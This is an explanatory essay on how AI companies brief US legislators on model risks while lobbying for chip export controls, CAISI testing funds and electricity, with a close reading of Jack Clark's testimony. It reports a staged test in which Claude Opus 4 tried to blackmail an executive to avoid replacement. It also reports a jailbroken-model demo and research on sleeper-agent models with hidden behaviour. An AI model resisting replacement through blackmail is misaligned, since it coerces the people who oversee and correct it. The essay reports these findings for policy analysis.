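# How AI companies brief legislators on the risks of their models while asking for policies

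## What happens when an AI company briefs legislators?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, regularly send people to legislatures to explain what their models can do and what dangers they have found in their own tests, and to ask for policies. A risk disclosure is a company's account of the dangers it has found in its own models or a rival's, and a policy request is the law, spending or official action it asks for. Companies often present both in the same meeting or document, and legislators then have to decide how much to believe a company that the resulting law would regulate.

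Most of the public record covers the dealings of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, with the US Congress in 2025 and 2026. Google, Microsoft and Meta spend more on lobbying than either, but fewer documents record what they have told legislators about the dangers of AI.

### The people on each side

A company's government-affairs team consists of the employees and hired lobbyists who represent it to legislators and officials. Some of the hired lobbyists work for outside firms that also serve competitors. *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, a tally by Issue One, which campaigns on money in politics, includes 31 lobbyists from firms that represent two or more of Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta paid for 86. For a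 technical briefing, the team may bring a colleague who tests models. Anthropic has brought Logan Graham, the head of its frontier red team, which tests the company's models for the harm they could do.

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Issue One and Axios, in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), both reviewed the filings for April to June 2026.

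| Company | Axios | Issue One |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | nearly $6 million |
| Google / Alphabet | $3.57 million (Google) | $5.3 million (Alphabet) |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | not given | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The gap in the Google row is probably there because the parent company's total includes filings that Google's own total leaves out. Anthropic's spending started low and has grown the fastest. It spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025.

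*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the latest with figures, again the most of any large technology firm. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news desk of the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the table's figures for the three companies add up to about $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts something that the other tallies leave out, so its $7.5 million is not comparable with the figures in the table.

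Companies must also list the subjects they lobbied on. Anthropic's list for the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met legislators in both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. These disclosures don't record what lobbyists said in meetings. Election donations are separate from lobbying spending and much larger. AI developers, executives and investors donated over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

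Members of Congress attend some briefings themselves, but staff do much of the listening. Personal staff work for one member and cover many subjects. Committee staff specialise; they prepare hearings and work on the text of bills, and those employed by the majority party largely control the committee's calendar. When the House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic to testify in November 2025, the relevant Republican chairmen told the company in their letter to direct any questions to the majority's staff (Garbarino, Ogles and Brecheen, 2025).

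An industry-funded trip in May 2026 suggests which aides companies most want to reach. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a nonprofit tied to a technology trade association flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other firms. The group included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the majority whip, and the legislative directors (the chief policy aides) of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force.

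Legislators depend on these briefings partly because few of them understand AI. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, said that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on" with AI, according to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). Even legislators with expertise would need the developer's consent to examine a model it had kept to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking. Some federal agencies had access, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, did not, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A committee therefore could not get a second opinion on Anthropic's claims about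 the model from the civilian agency best placed to give one.

### What the companies bring, and what they ask for

Most risk disclosures are based on two kinds of document, both written by the developer. A system card, published with a new model, reports the developer's tests of that one model's capability and safety. A risk report periodically assesses the danger from all of the developer's models, including those used only internally, which can be more capable than any on sale.

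The policy requests fall under four heads.

Export controls are rules that forbid, or require a license for, the sale or transfer of chips, models or technology to foreign countries or persons. Developers usually have in mind controls on the advanced chips that Chinese competitors would need, but the rules can also apply to a developer's own models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

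Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would bar states from enacting new AI regulations for three years. It would also require large developers to undergo safety audits by outside parties twice a year.

Liability protection limits when someone can sue or penalise a company for harm. Shaw reported that the trade association behind the Austin trip lobbies for limits on developers' liability, along with preemption and voluntary safety standards.

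To supply data centres with electricity, companies request power plants, transmission lines, and quicker permission to build them. Meta's lobbyists listed energy infrastructure among their subjects in the second quarter of 2026.

### What each form of briefing leaves on the record

Of the ways a company can brief legislators, a public hearing leaves the fullest record. The witness submits written testimony, then answers questions aloud, under oath if the committee requires it, and the committee keeps a transcript. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, appeared in June 2025 before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), he argued that the United States can win the race to build powerful AI and that winning is not enough without safety. The text is public, so anyone can hold the company to what he said.

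After a hearing, members can send the witness questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing for publication. This gives the company time to choose its words, but a legislator can quote the written answers back to it years later. Representative Seth Moulton asked Clark which international norms on the military use of AI should be non-negotiable. Clark (2025) answered in *Questions for the Record* eleven weeks after the hearing, opening with a statement of Anthropic's commitment to safe and responsible AI.

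Policy papers and letters to committees also put claims in writing, but nobody cross-examines the companies on them. Outside experts can then cite these documents. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee as an outside expert in April, cited OpenAI's letter to the House select committee, a Google threat report and an Anthropic paper in one footnote. Two of the titles mention distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A senator who heard the same point from a company's lobbyist and then from an independent witness might count it as two pieces of evidence, even though both came from the companies.

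Draft bill text is the most exact form a policy request can take, and often the hardest to trace. A company may give staff the wording it wants, but the public normally sees only what the sponsor releases. Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft four days after the aides returned from Austin. That is too little time to write a draft of that length, so the timing is evidence of the industry's access to the people involved but little evidence of who wrote the bill.

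A closed briefing produces no public transcript, so outsiders learn what attendees choose to tell reporters. Live demonstrations usually take place in closed briefings. They let members see a model working, but the company chooses and sets up the task.

The law also restricts what people may repeat from a classified briefing, and what does get out can be hard to interpret. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in May 2026 that General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), had briefed him on Mythos, but he declined to give details. On June 11, at a public hearing on another subject, Warner said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named Rudd as his source. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) then quoted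 an unnamed official who gave a narrower account: Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The public cannot tell whether Rudd described Mythos exploiting vulnerabilities or only finding them.

### The House Homeland Security Committee and Mythos

The best-documented series of briefings took place before Garbarino's committee in the spring of 2026 and grew out of a risk disclosure. On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a Chinese espionage campaign that used its AI. Thirteen days later the committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the head of Google's cloud business to testify, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025). Graham and Royal Hansen, a Google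 vice president for security engineering, testified for the companies at the December hearing instead. Amodei's absence may not have mattered for technical questions, since Graham runs the tests.

Much of what followed took place in private. In March 2026 Clark discussed distillation and export controls. On April 23 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the committee's staff a classified briefing on their new models with hacking skills, GPT-5.4-Cyber and Mythos Preview. The public details come from an unnamed committee aide and the two companies, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. According to the aide, the sessions covered critical infrastructure security and touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate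 committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do.

A day earlier, researchers with no model to sell had given members a demonstration. They came from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism research centre and showed models with their safety limits removed, concealing the models' names. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that Garbarino asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Members called the demonstration "really scary", and Garbarino later described Mythos in similar terms. Legislators' alarm after a demonstration is therefore poor evidence of whether the presenter's motives are self-interested.

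On May 13 Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to the committee's members behind closed doors. Graham, from testing, and Josh Tilstra, from the national security programs and policy team, led the session for the company, according to a report in The Hill that CyberScoop cited in *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. Several of the members with most responsibility for the subject could not attend, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, and Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chairman and senior Democrat of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Ramirez's office said that staff would brief her.

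Three accounts exist of what Anthropic showed, and they differ in strength. The weakest is a committee aide's, that members saw how AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". Representative Lou Correa, a California Democrat, went further in Nickel and Miller (2026), *New era of cyber threats*: the presenters had shown "how to break into my bank account", and with the weakness they found "they would be able to" get in and steal. Garbarino, speaking at a Punchbowl News event in June, described an accomplished fact. In his words, which the committee published in *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026), the presenters told the model to find a flaw in a bank and empty accounts, "and it then went and did it", after which it repaired the flaw. Neither man's remarks settle whether this was a real bank or a mock-up built for the occasion, and the difference matters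 a good deal to anyone who wants to know how much danger the demonstration proved. (How Mythos fared when outsiders tested it is a separate matter.)

Members asked whether the government was using Mythos and why CISA was not. They also asked about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it resisted certain military uses of Claude. Garbarino asked when China would catch up and thought it might be only six to twelve months behind. Afterwards he said CISA should have access to Mythos to check government systems for holes. By June he was also saying that a federal AI law should include preemption, though nothing he said ties that view to the demonstration. Access to a company's product is the request that members made most plainly, by name and on the record, though it is not one of the four usual policy requests.

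Three weeks later, Ogles's subcommittee covered some of the same topics at a public hearing. No one from Anthropic or OpenAI testified. Sandra Joyce of Google supported cybersecurity grants for the operators of water and power systems. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, said foreign models had once trailed American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trailed by roughly four to six. He thought distillation had contributed to the narrowing gap, according to the committee's summary, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

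The evidence that chips came up on May 13 is weaker. An unnamed attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties wanted to preserve the American advantage in AI, "which basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power", meaning the supply of chips that AI runs on. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* gave a similar account, citing an unnamed person familiar with the demonstration, who added that members discussed how to keep advanced chips from China. Both sources called the session "productive", and they may be the same person. Neither outlet said whether its source worked for Congress or the company. Both accounts describe what members cared about, but they don't establish who raised the subject or whether Graham or Tilstra asked for export controls. Anthropic did report lobbying on export controls that quarter.

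## Do the risk findings support the requests for chip export controls and more electricity?

Anthropic asked for chip controls in Jack Clark's testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on June 25, 2025, whatever it asked for at the closed Mythos session in May 2026. The testimony is a public document, with a short main text and a long addendum, that contains both the company's test results and its requests. Clark's written answers in September expanded on both. Readers can therefore check how much the results support each request.

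### What Clark reported and what he asked for

In one test, Anthropic's testers asked Claude Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional firm. They gave it emails implying that the firm would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions, Claude tried to blackmail the executive by threatening to reveal the affair. Clark did not say how often this happened. He called the situation extreme, said Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in the real world, and noted that models from every major developer did similar things under test.

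The remaining results concern R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, and R1-0528, an update released that May. Anthropic ran both through some of the tests it uses on Claude and judged each to be about six months behind the US frontier at release.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons | not given | 4 | 13 and 12 (two Claude 4 models) |
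| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, score out of 100 | about 17 | about 22 | about 50 (Sonnet 3.7); over 80 (Sonnet 4) |
| Speeding up the training of another model, median gain | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Sonnet 3.6); 200% (Opus 4) |
| Ten hard hacking challenges | 0% on one, no better than about 80% on any | about 40% on that one, 100% on three | Sonnet 4 succeeded more often; Sonnet 3.6 beat R1-0528 on six of the ten |

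Claude led except on the hardest questions in one test of biological weaponisation, where the R1 models scored higher than the newest Claude models and both scored higher than human experts.

In the main text Clark made three recommendations. The government should maintain and strengthen controls on exports of advanced chips to China. It should pay for more testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. And it should adopt AI faster across its own agencies. The addendum contains a fourth request, for 50 gigawatts of net new generating capacity by 2027. It also asks for export restrictions on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. (The controls that the Commerce Department put on two of Anthropic's own models a year later were the first on access to a running model, according to legal commentators whom *Sovereign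 by necessity?* (2026) cites.)

### How much 24 questions can show

R1-0528 refused 17% of the 24 questions about biological weapons, while the two Claude models refused 54% and 50%. These rates are imprecise because the sample is small. If the questions are representative of others on the topic, the 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 36% for R1-0528, and 35% to 72% and 31% to 69% for the Claude models.

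The gap is still probably real. If R1-0528 and the first Claude model were equally likely to refuse, a difference of nine or more questions would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. For the second Claude model, where the difference was eight, the figure is about 3%. The size of the gap is much less certain, since the first comparison is consistent with anything from roughly 10 to 58 percentage points.

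These calculations assume that each model answered each question once. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and Clark did not say how many times Anthropic asked. A first refusal is also an unreliable measure of a safeguard, because a user can reword the request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which compares Chinese and American models, allows an automated search up to 64 attempts per request to get past a refusal.

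Claude's own score is a bigger problem for Clark's argument than the sample size. Experts had rated all the questions as concerning, but one Claude model did not refuse 11 of them and the other did not refuse 12. Clark faulted R1-0528 for falling below an "expected 50% refusal threshold", but one Claude model just met that threshold and the other exceeded it by one question. He did not explain where the threshold came from, or whether Anthropic's other safeguards would have blocked the questions that Claude let through.

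The committee seems to have formed a stronger impression. Representative Haley Stevens wrote in her follow-up questions that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". In his reply, Clark repeated the figures of 4, 13 and 12, which contradict her claim, but he did not tell her she was wrong.

### From the test results to chip controls

Clark never set out the steps between his results and chip controls. With the gaps filled in, the argument needs something like these premises:

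1. Chinese models are becoming able to help people do serious harm.
2. Chinese developers do not restrain their models, and will not do so when the models are more capable.
3. With fewer advanced chips, Chinese developers would reach dangerous capabilities later or not at all.
4. The United States can enforce controls well enough to have that effect.
5. American developers will handle the same capabilities more safely, so delaying only the Chinese ones reduces the danger.

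Anthropic's tests did not show that R1 was dangerous. In June Clark told the committee that DeepSeek's systems "exhibit the same risks" as Claude but lacked the same interventions. In September he conceded that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". The September statement fits his numbers better, since 22 points out of 100 on pathogen work is far below 80. OpenAI had likewise told the White House in March 2025 that R1 was noteworthy for reasons other than its capabilities.

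The rise in test scores supports chip controls better than the current scores do. Claude's score on the pathogen tests rose from about 50 to over 80 between the models of February and May 2025. If Chinese developers stay six months behind, one of them would have reached the higher score around November, and DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to download. A freely available model that scores 80 and refuses only one dangerous question in six would be a far more serious concern than R1. Chip controls also take years to have their full effect, so a legislator who waits for a dangerous Chinese model before restricting chips will act too late. This argument is reasonable, but it is a forecast, and it depends on how much a model that scores 80 would help someone trying to make a weapon, which Clark did not say. He said only that if a model outscored the best American models on these tests,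 Anthropic would think its capabilities worthy of national security attention. That threshold sets no limit on how high American models can score.

The evidence that Chinese developers lack restraint is decent for DeepSeek but thin for the country as a whole. R1-0528 refused little, and DeepSeek had published no policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Clark also reported that R1, acting as a content moderator, showed a bias that matched Chinese Communist Party restrictions, and that both R1 models gave harsher ratings to criticism of human rights violations by several other governments, including the American one. This bias suggests that DeepSeek could shape what its model would say when it wanted to, so the missing biological safeguards look more like a choice than an inability. Testing that inference properly requires comparing political requests with equally severe non-political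 ones, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* does. Political bias does not itself make a model more useful to a bioterrorist. CAISI has since run its own tests on DeepSeek's models. No test of R1 can settle whether Chinese developers would leave a model unguarded once it could really help start a pandemic, and China's government would have its own reasons to object to that.

None of Anthropic's model tests bears on whether fewer chips would slow China down. Clark relied instead on press reports and on remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Reports said that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's main alternative supplier. Clark described Liang's remarks differently in two answers. In one, he said that Chinese labs need up to four times as much computing power for the same result, and in the other, that DeepSeek has a fourfold disadvantage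 in computing power. The first version is about how efficiently the labs use their chips, and the second is about how many chips they have, which is the only one of the two that export controls directly affect.

R1's history can be used to argue for or against export controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek reported training the model underneath R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American controls. Clark thought DeepSeek had probably bought its H800s before the government tightened the rules in October 2023, which would mean R1 benefited from a gap in the controls that has since closed. But he also wrote that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. The first controls were already in force by then, so a sceptic can argue that Chinese engineers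 adapted to them.

Evidence from outside the companies is just as divided. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute, gave a House committee an estimate by the former official Chris McGuire that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027 (FDD, 2026). That suggests the hardware gap is holding. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a lead in AI never lasts, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Clark's partial answer to such figures is that some public tests showed R1-0528 approaching the frontier, but Anthropic's unpublished tests did not.

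Enforcement is the weakest part of the export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume, but don't provide, ways to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot chips diverted through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power in the cloud. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies get around the controls through the cloud and also buy large volumes of advanced chips lawfully. Clark openly acknowledged the problem, citing a $390 million scheme to move servers to DeepSeek through Singapore. He also objected to the government's decision to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and supported a $303 million budget for the bureau that enforces the rules. These facts support closing loopholes more directly than any test of R1 does.

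Even perfectly enforced chip controls would leave some of the danger in place. They may slow the training of later models, but according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), they "cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights that are already trained". This limit applies to R1, whose weights are already trained.

Clark's findings most weaken his claim that American developers handle dangerous capabilities more safely. On Anthropic's pathogen tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than three and a half times as high as DeepSeek's R1-0528. In June 2025, a would-be attacker who got past Claude's refusals would, on most of these measures, have gotten better help from Claude than from DeepSeek. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November used Claude, and chip controls on China would not have prevented it.

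Clark's side has a good reply, though he did not emphasize it. Anthropic runs Claude on its own systems, so it can watch for misuse and close accounts. A person who downloads R1 can run it unobserved and retrain it until it refuses nothing. That makes R1 more dangerous in this respect, but the same is true of any model whose weights anyone can download, and American companies, including Meta, have released such models too. Stevens asked about this, and whether Congress should consider licensing such models. Clark answered that the government should be able to test all frontier models, foreign or domestic, open or proprietary, but he did not address licensing.

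The blackmail experiment adds very little to the case for chip controls. Clark said it represented a risk that "we can manage" at home but not in China. In the experiment, the best model from Clark's company, Anthropic, attempted blackmail in a staged setting, and competitors' models did much the same. This is not evidence that Americans can manage the problem. At most, the experiment supports the controls by showing that Anthropic looked for the behaviour and published what it found, since a legislator may reasonably prefer that powerful AI come from companies that do so.

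One serious case for chip controls does not depend on these results. Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told the same committee in April 2026 that controls had kept China from closing the gap in computing power. He argued that the first country whose AI meaningfully speeds up its own improvement may gain a lead that nobody can overtake. At that hearing, Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, disputed that there is a race to a single finish, saying that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Alperovitch and Chan disagree about strategy, and measuring how often models refuse weapons questions would not resolve that. Legislators also go from warning about weapons to proposing chip measures without help from Anthropic. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The US Must Win the AI Race*, chairman John Moolenaar warns that AI could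 soon give non-state groups instructions for bioweapons, and he includes location tracking for advanced chips in the framework that follows.

### Testing capacity and government purchases

Clark's findings support his request for CAISI funding far better than his requests for chip export controls and more electricity. The funding request depends on two main premises: that models can have dangerous abilities which public tests misjudge, and that developers cannot be left to find them alone. Anthropic's comparison of public and private tests of R1-0528 supports the first. Clark supported the second when he acknowledged that Anthropic's national security expertise is limited compared with the government's. Claude's high score on pathogen work counts against the argument for chip controls, but both that score and the blackmail experiment are good reasons to fund a body that tests American models.

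The request had limits, since testing is voluntary under Anthropic's existing agreement with the government, and Clark stressed that the company "retains full autonomy" over when and whether to release a model. The findings are no reason to keep testing voluntary. If a model could help with a pathogen, the reason for testing it applies whether or not its developer agrees.

In this part of the addendum, Clark draws a backwards inference from research Anthropic published in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Clark wrote that this work shows some risks are hard to test for, "which underscores a need for trust in AI model developers." But developers rely on tests too, so if tests can miss hidden behaviour, a developer's assurance that its model is safe is weaker evidence. The finding is a reason to give outsiders more access, and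 perhaps to be cautious about release.

The risk findings do not support the request for faster government purchasing. Clark wanted agencies to buy directly from AI developers, to approve whole "model families" instead of each new version, and eventually to give every government worker an AI assistant. He reasoned that agencies which use AI work faster and come to understand it better. This is plausible, and he could cite Anthropic's government models, which he said all 18 US intelligence agencies were using. But the blackmail experiment involved an AI assistant with access to an organisation's email, which is close to the job he was proposing.

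Clark's own data also count against approving model families as a unit. He described R1-0528 as only a slight modification of R1, yet its success rate on one hacking challenge rose from 0% to about 40%. A reviewer who approved the January version and then accepted the May version without a new review would have missed that increase. Clark also listed as an advantage of the government models that they refuse less often when handling classified material, while in the same addendum he faulted DeepSeek for refusing too little. The two positions can be consistent, since vetted analysts on a secure network are different from anonymous members of the public, but a legislator can learn little from a refusal rate without knowing who is asking.

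### Distillation as an argument for chip controls

In early 2026 the companies brought Congress a different kind of finding, about Chinese developers' conduct towards American developers. On February 12 OpenAI sent the select committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. In the passages quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI says that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees got around its access restrictions using third-party routers that hid where requests came from, and that employees wrote code to collect outputs for training. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that the memo described possible attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons.

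Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which dominates discussion in Congress, therefore accounted for about 1% of the exchanges.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from industry partners. Some of the details are persuasive. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and it watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Anthropic shared the technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, but the public has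 only its description of the evidence.

The claim that Chinese developers copied American models on a large scale is still well supported. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Google separately disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting the reasoning of its Gemini models. Toner, who does not sell AI models, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the evidence of Chinese distillation is strong.

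Some of the apparent further confirmation comes from the companies themselves. In April 2025 the select committee concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models. It had met US industry leaders while preparing that report and had a statement from an unnamed OpenAI executive, according to CyberScoop. A year later Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, cited this conclusion back to the committee as support for the charge in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Mahmood also mentioned that the model R1 was built on often identified itself as ChatGPT. This suggests distillation, but a model can also pick up the habit from ChatGPT text on the open web.

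The argument from copying to chip controls is much weaker. Anthropic argued that the rapid advances of these Chinese developers depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips would limit distillation as well as ordinary training. But Anthropic gave no estimate of how many chips the three campaigns needed. It also said that distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. If so, copying saves computing power, and a developer short of chips has more reason to do it. Most of the computing during the copying itself happens on the chips that run Claude.

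A weaker version of Anthropic's argument could still hold despite this. Toner explained that distillation works only as one part of a larger training process, most commonly as a source of training data. A developer still needs chips to train on what it has copied and to run the model for customers, so having fewer chips would make the copied data less useful. That supports keeping the existing controls, but it does not establish how much tighter they should be.

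How much of China's progress came from copying is unknown. If the average exchange ran to 1,000 words, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion words, under 1% of the multi-trillion-word collections used to train frontier models. But the copiers were targeting reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which a small amount of good data can improve a lot, and Mahmood thinks DeepSeek's first effort needed only a few thousand samples.

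Mahmood's main argument that distillation has a large effect is that Chinese models have trailed American ones by a steady seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group. He argued that copying would naturally produce such a regular lag, while independent invention would be very unlikely to. But reading published research and hiring people who know how the leading developers work would also produce a regular lag. The lag also began about two years before the first widely publicized distillation case. Mahmood acknowledged that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate. Toner thought it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She listed their own inventiveness, cyber intrusions and stolen trade secrets among the other factors.

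Anthropic's arguments of 2025 and 2026 leave little that could count against chip controls. In September 2025 Clark said that DeepSeek's failure to release another major model was probably an effect of the controls. In February 2026 Anthropic warned against reading rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the controls had failed, because, it said, the progress was partly copied. Both claims may be true, but together they make slow and fast Chinese progress equally compatible with effective controls, so a legislator should ask Anthropic what result would change its mind. A Chinese model that keeps pace after American companies have stopped the copying could be one such result.

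The safety part of the argument also has gaps. Anthropic said that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since someone copying a model has no reason to collect its refusals. But Anthropic reported no test of a distilled model, and its list of what the three companies sought included nothing biological. In its April 2026 memo on distillation, the White House warned that foreign developers could deliberately strip out safeguards. It also said that copied models could appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If the copies only appear to match, they have less of the originals' dangerous ability than their benchmark scores imply.

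Others who read the same disclosures asked for different policies. FDD responded to OpenAI's memo by recommending more support for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. Toner wanted the Justice Department to assure AI companies that sharing information about attacks would not break antitrust law. She also warned that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for instance by restricting how American companies sell their products. Sharing information and policing accounts address the copying more directly than chip controls do.

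### Electricity

Clark based his request for 50 gigawatts on claims about industrial capacity, not on any finding about danger. He argued that AI data centres need a great deal of power, that China is expanding its supply quickly, and that America could lose ground. A legislator can judge these claims without knowing anything about refusals or blackmail.

The number itself is open to question. A month after the testimony, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) said AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, a year later than the date Clark had given Congress. That figure was a total for AI, whereas Clark had spoken of net new generation. Anthropic expected one training run for a frontier model to need a 5-gigawatt data centre in 2028. With a handful of American companies competing, training would need 20 to 25 gigawatts. Many experts expect running models for users to take about as much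 power as training them, or more, which brings the total to at least 40 to 50 gigawatts. Outside forecasts gave some support. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 56 gigawatts for AI in the United States by 2028, and RAND projected 117 gigawatts worldwide. At the time of these forecasts, the United States accounted for almost half of the power used by data centres.

The same method gives a much smaller figure for 2027, Clark's date. Anthropic expected a training run that year to need 2 gigawatts. Four or five companies would need 8 to 10 gigawatts for training, or 16 to 20 including the power to run the models. Customer use could raise that, and builders have to work ahead of demand, but 50 gigawatts by 2027 is hard to derive from Anthropic's own assumptions. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* later stated a need for at least 50 gigawatts "over the next several years".

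In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), urged the White House to set a national target of 100 gigawatts of new electricity capacity a year. The target covers ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old plants as well as AI, so it cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 50 gigawatts. The target is nearly double the 51 gigawatts that Lehane said the country added in 2024. OpenAI's own announced sites came to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity.

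Lehane's main evidence was an "electron gap" between China, which added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, and America, which added 51. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) had used the same comparison a month earlier. But China's figure covers capacity for every purpose, from steelworks to air conditioning, and does not measure computing power for AI. Lehane also wrote that China accounted for more than half of global growth and America for 12%, but the 12% looks wrong. If 51 gigawatts were 12% of the world's new capacity, the world would have added 425 gigawatts, less than China alone. The 12% is either America's addition as a share of China's or a figure from some other measure.

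The closest thing to a safety argument for more electricity was in a letter OpenAI sent to the leaders of both chambers of Congress on May 26, 2026. Lehane (2026) reported that frontier systems had become much better, from one generation to the next, at both threatening critical infrastructure and helping to defend it. He asked Congress and the administration to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and operators with which the government could run the strongest models. The reasoning holds up fairly well, because if attackers' tools improve within months and data centres take years to build, defenders who wait to start building will not have the computing power in time. Lehane noted that Los Alamos National Laboratory could run OpenAI's o3 model for secure research because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

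The letter gives no test results for the jump and no figure for the power required. That power would serve government computing, which is a small part of a plan to build 100 gigawatts a year. If true, everything Lehane wrote about cyber risk would give legislators a reason to buy secure computing for agencies, but not to speed up power plants for commercial data centres.

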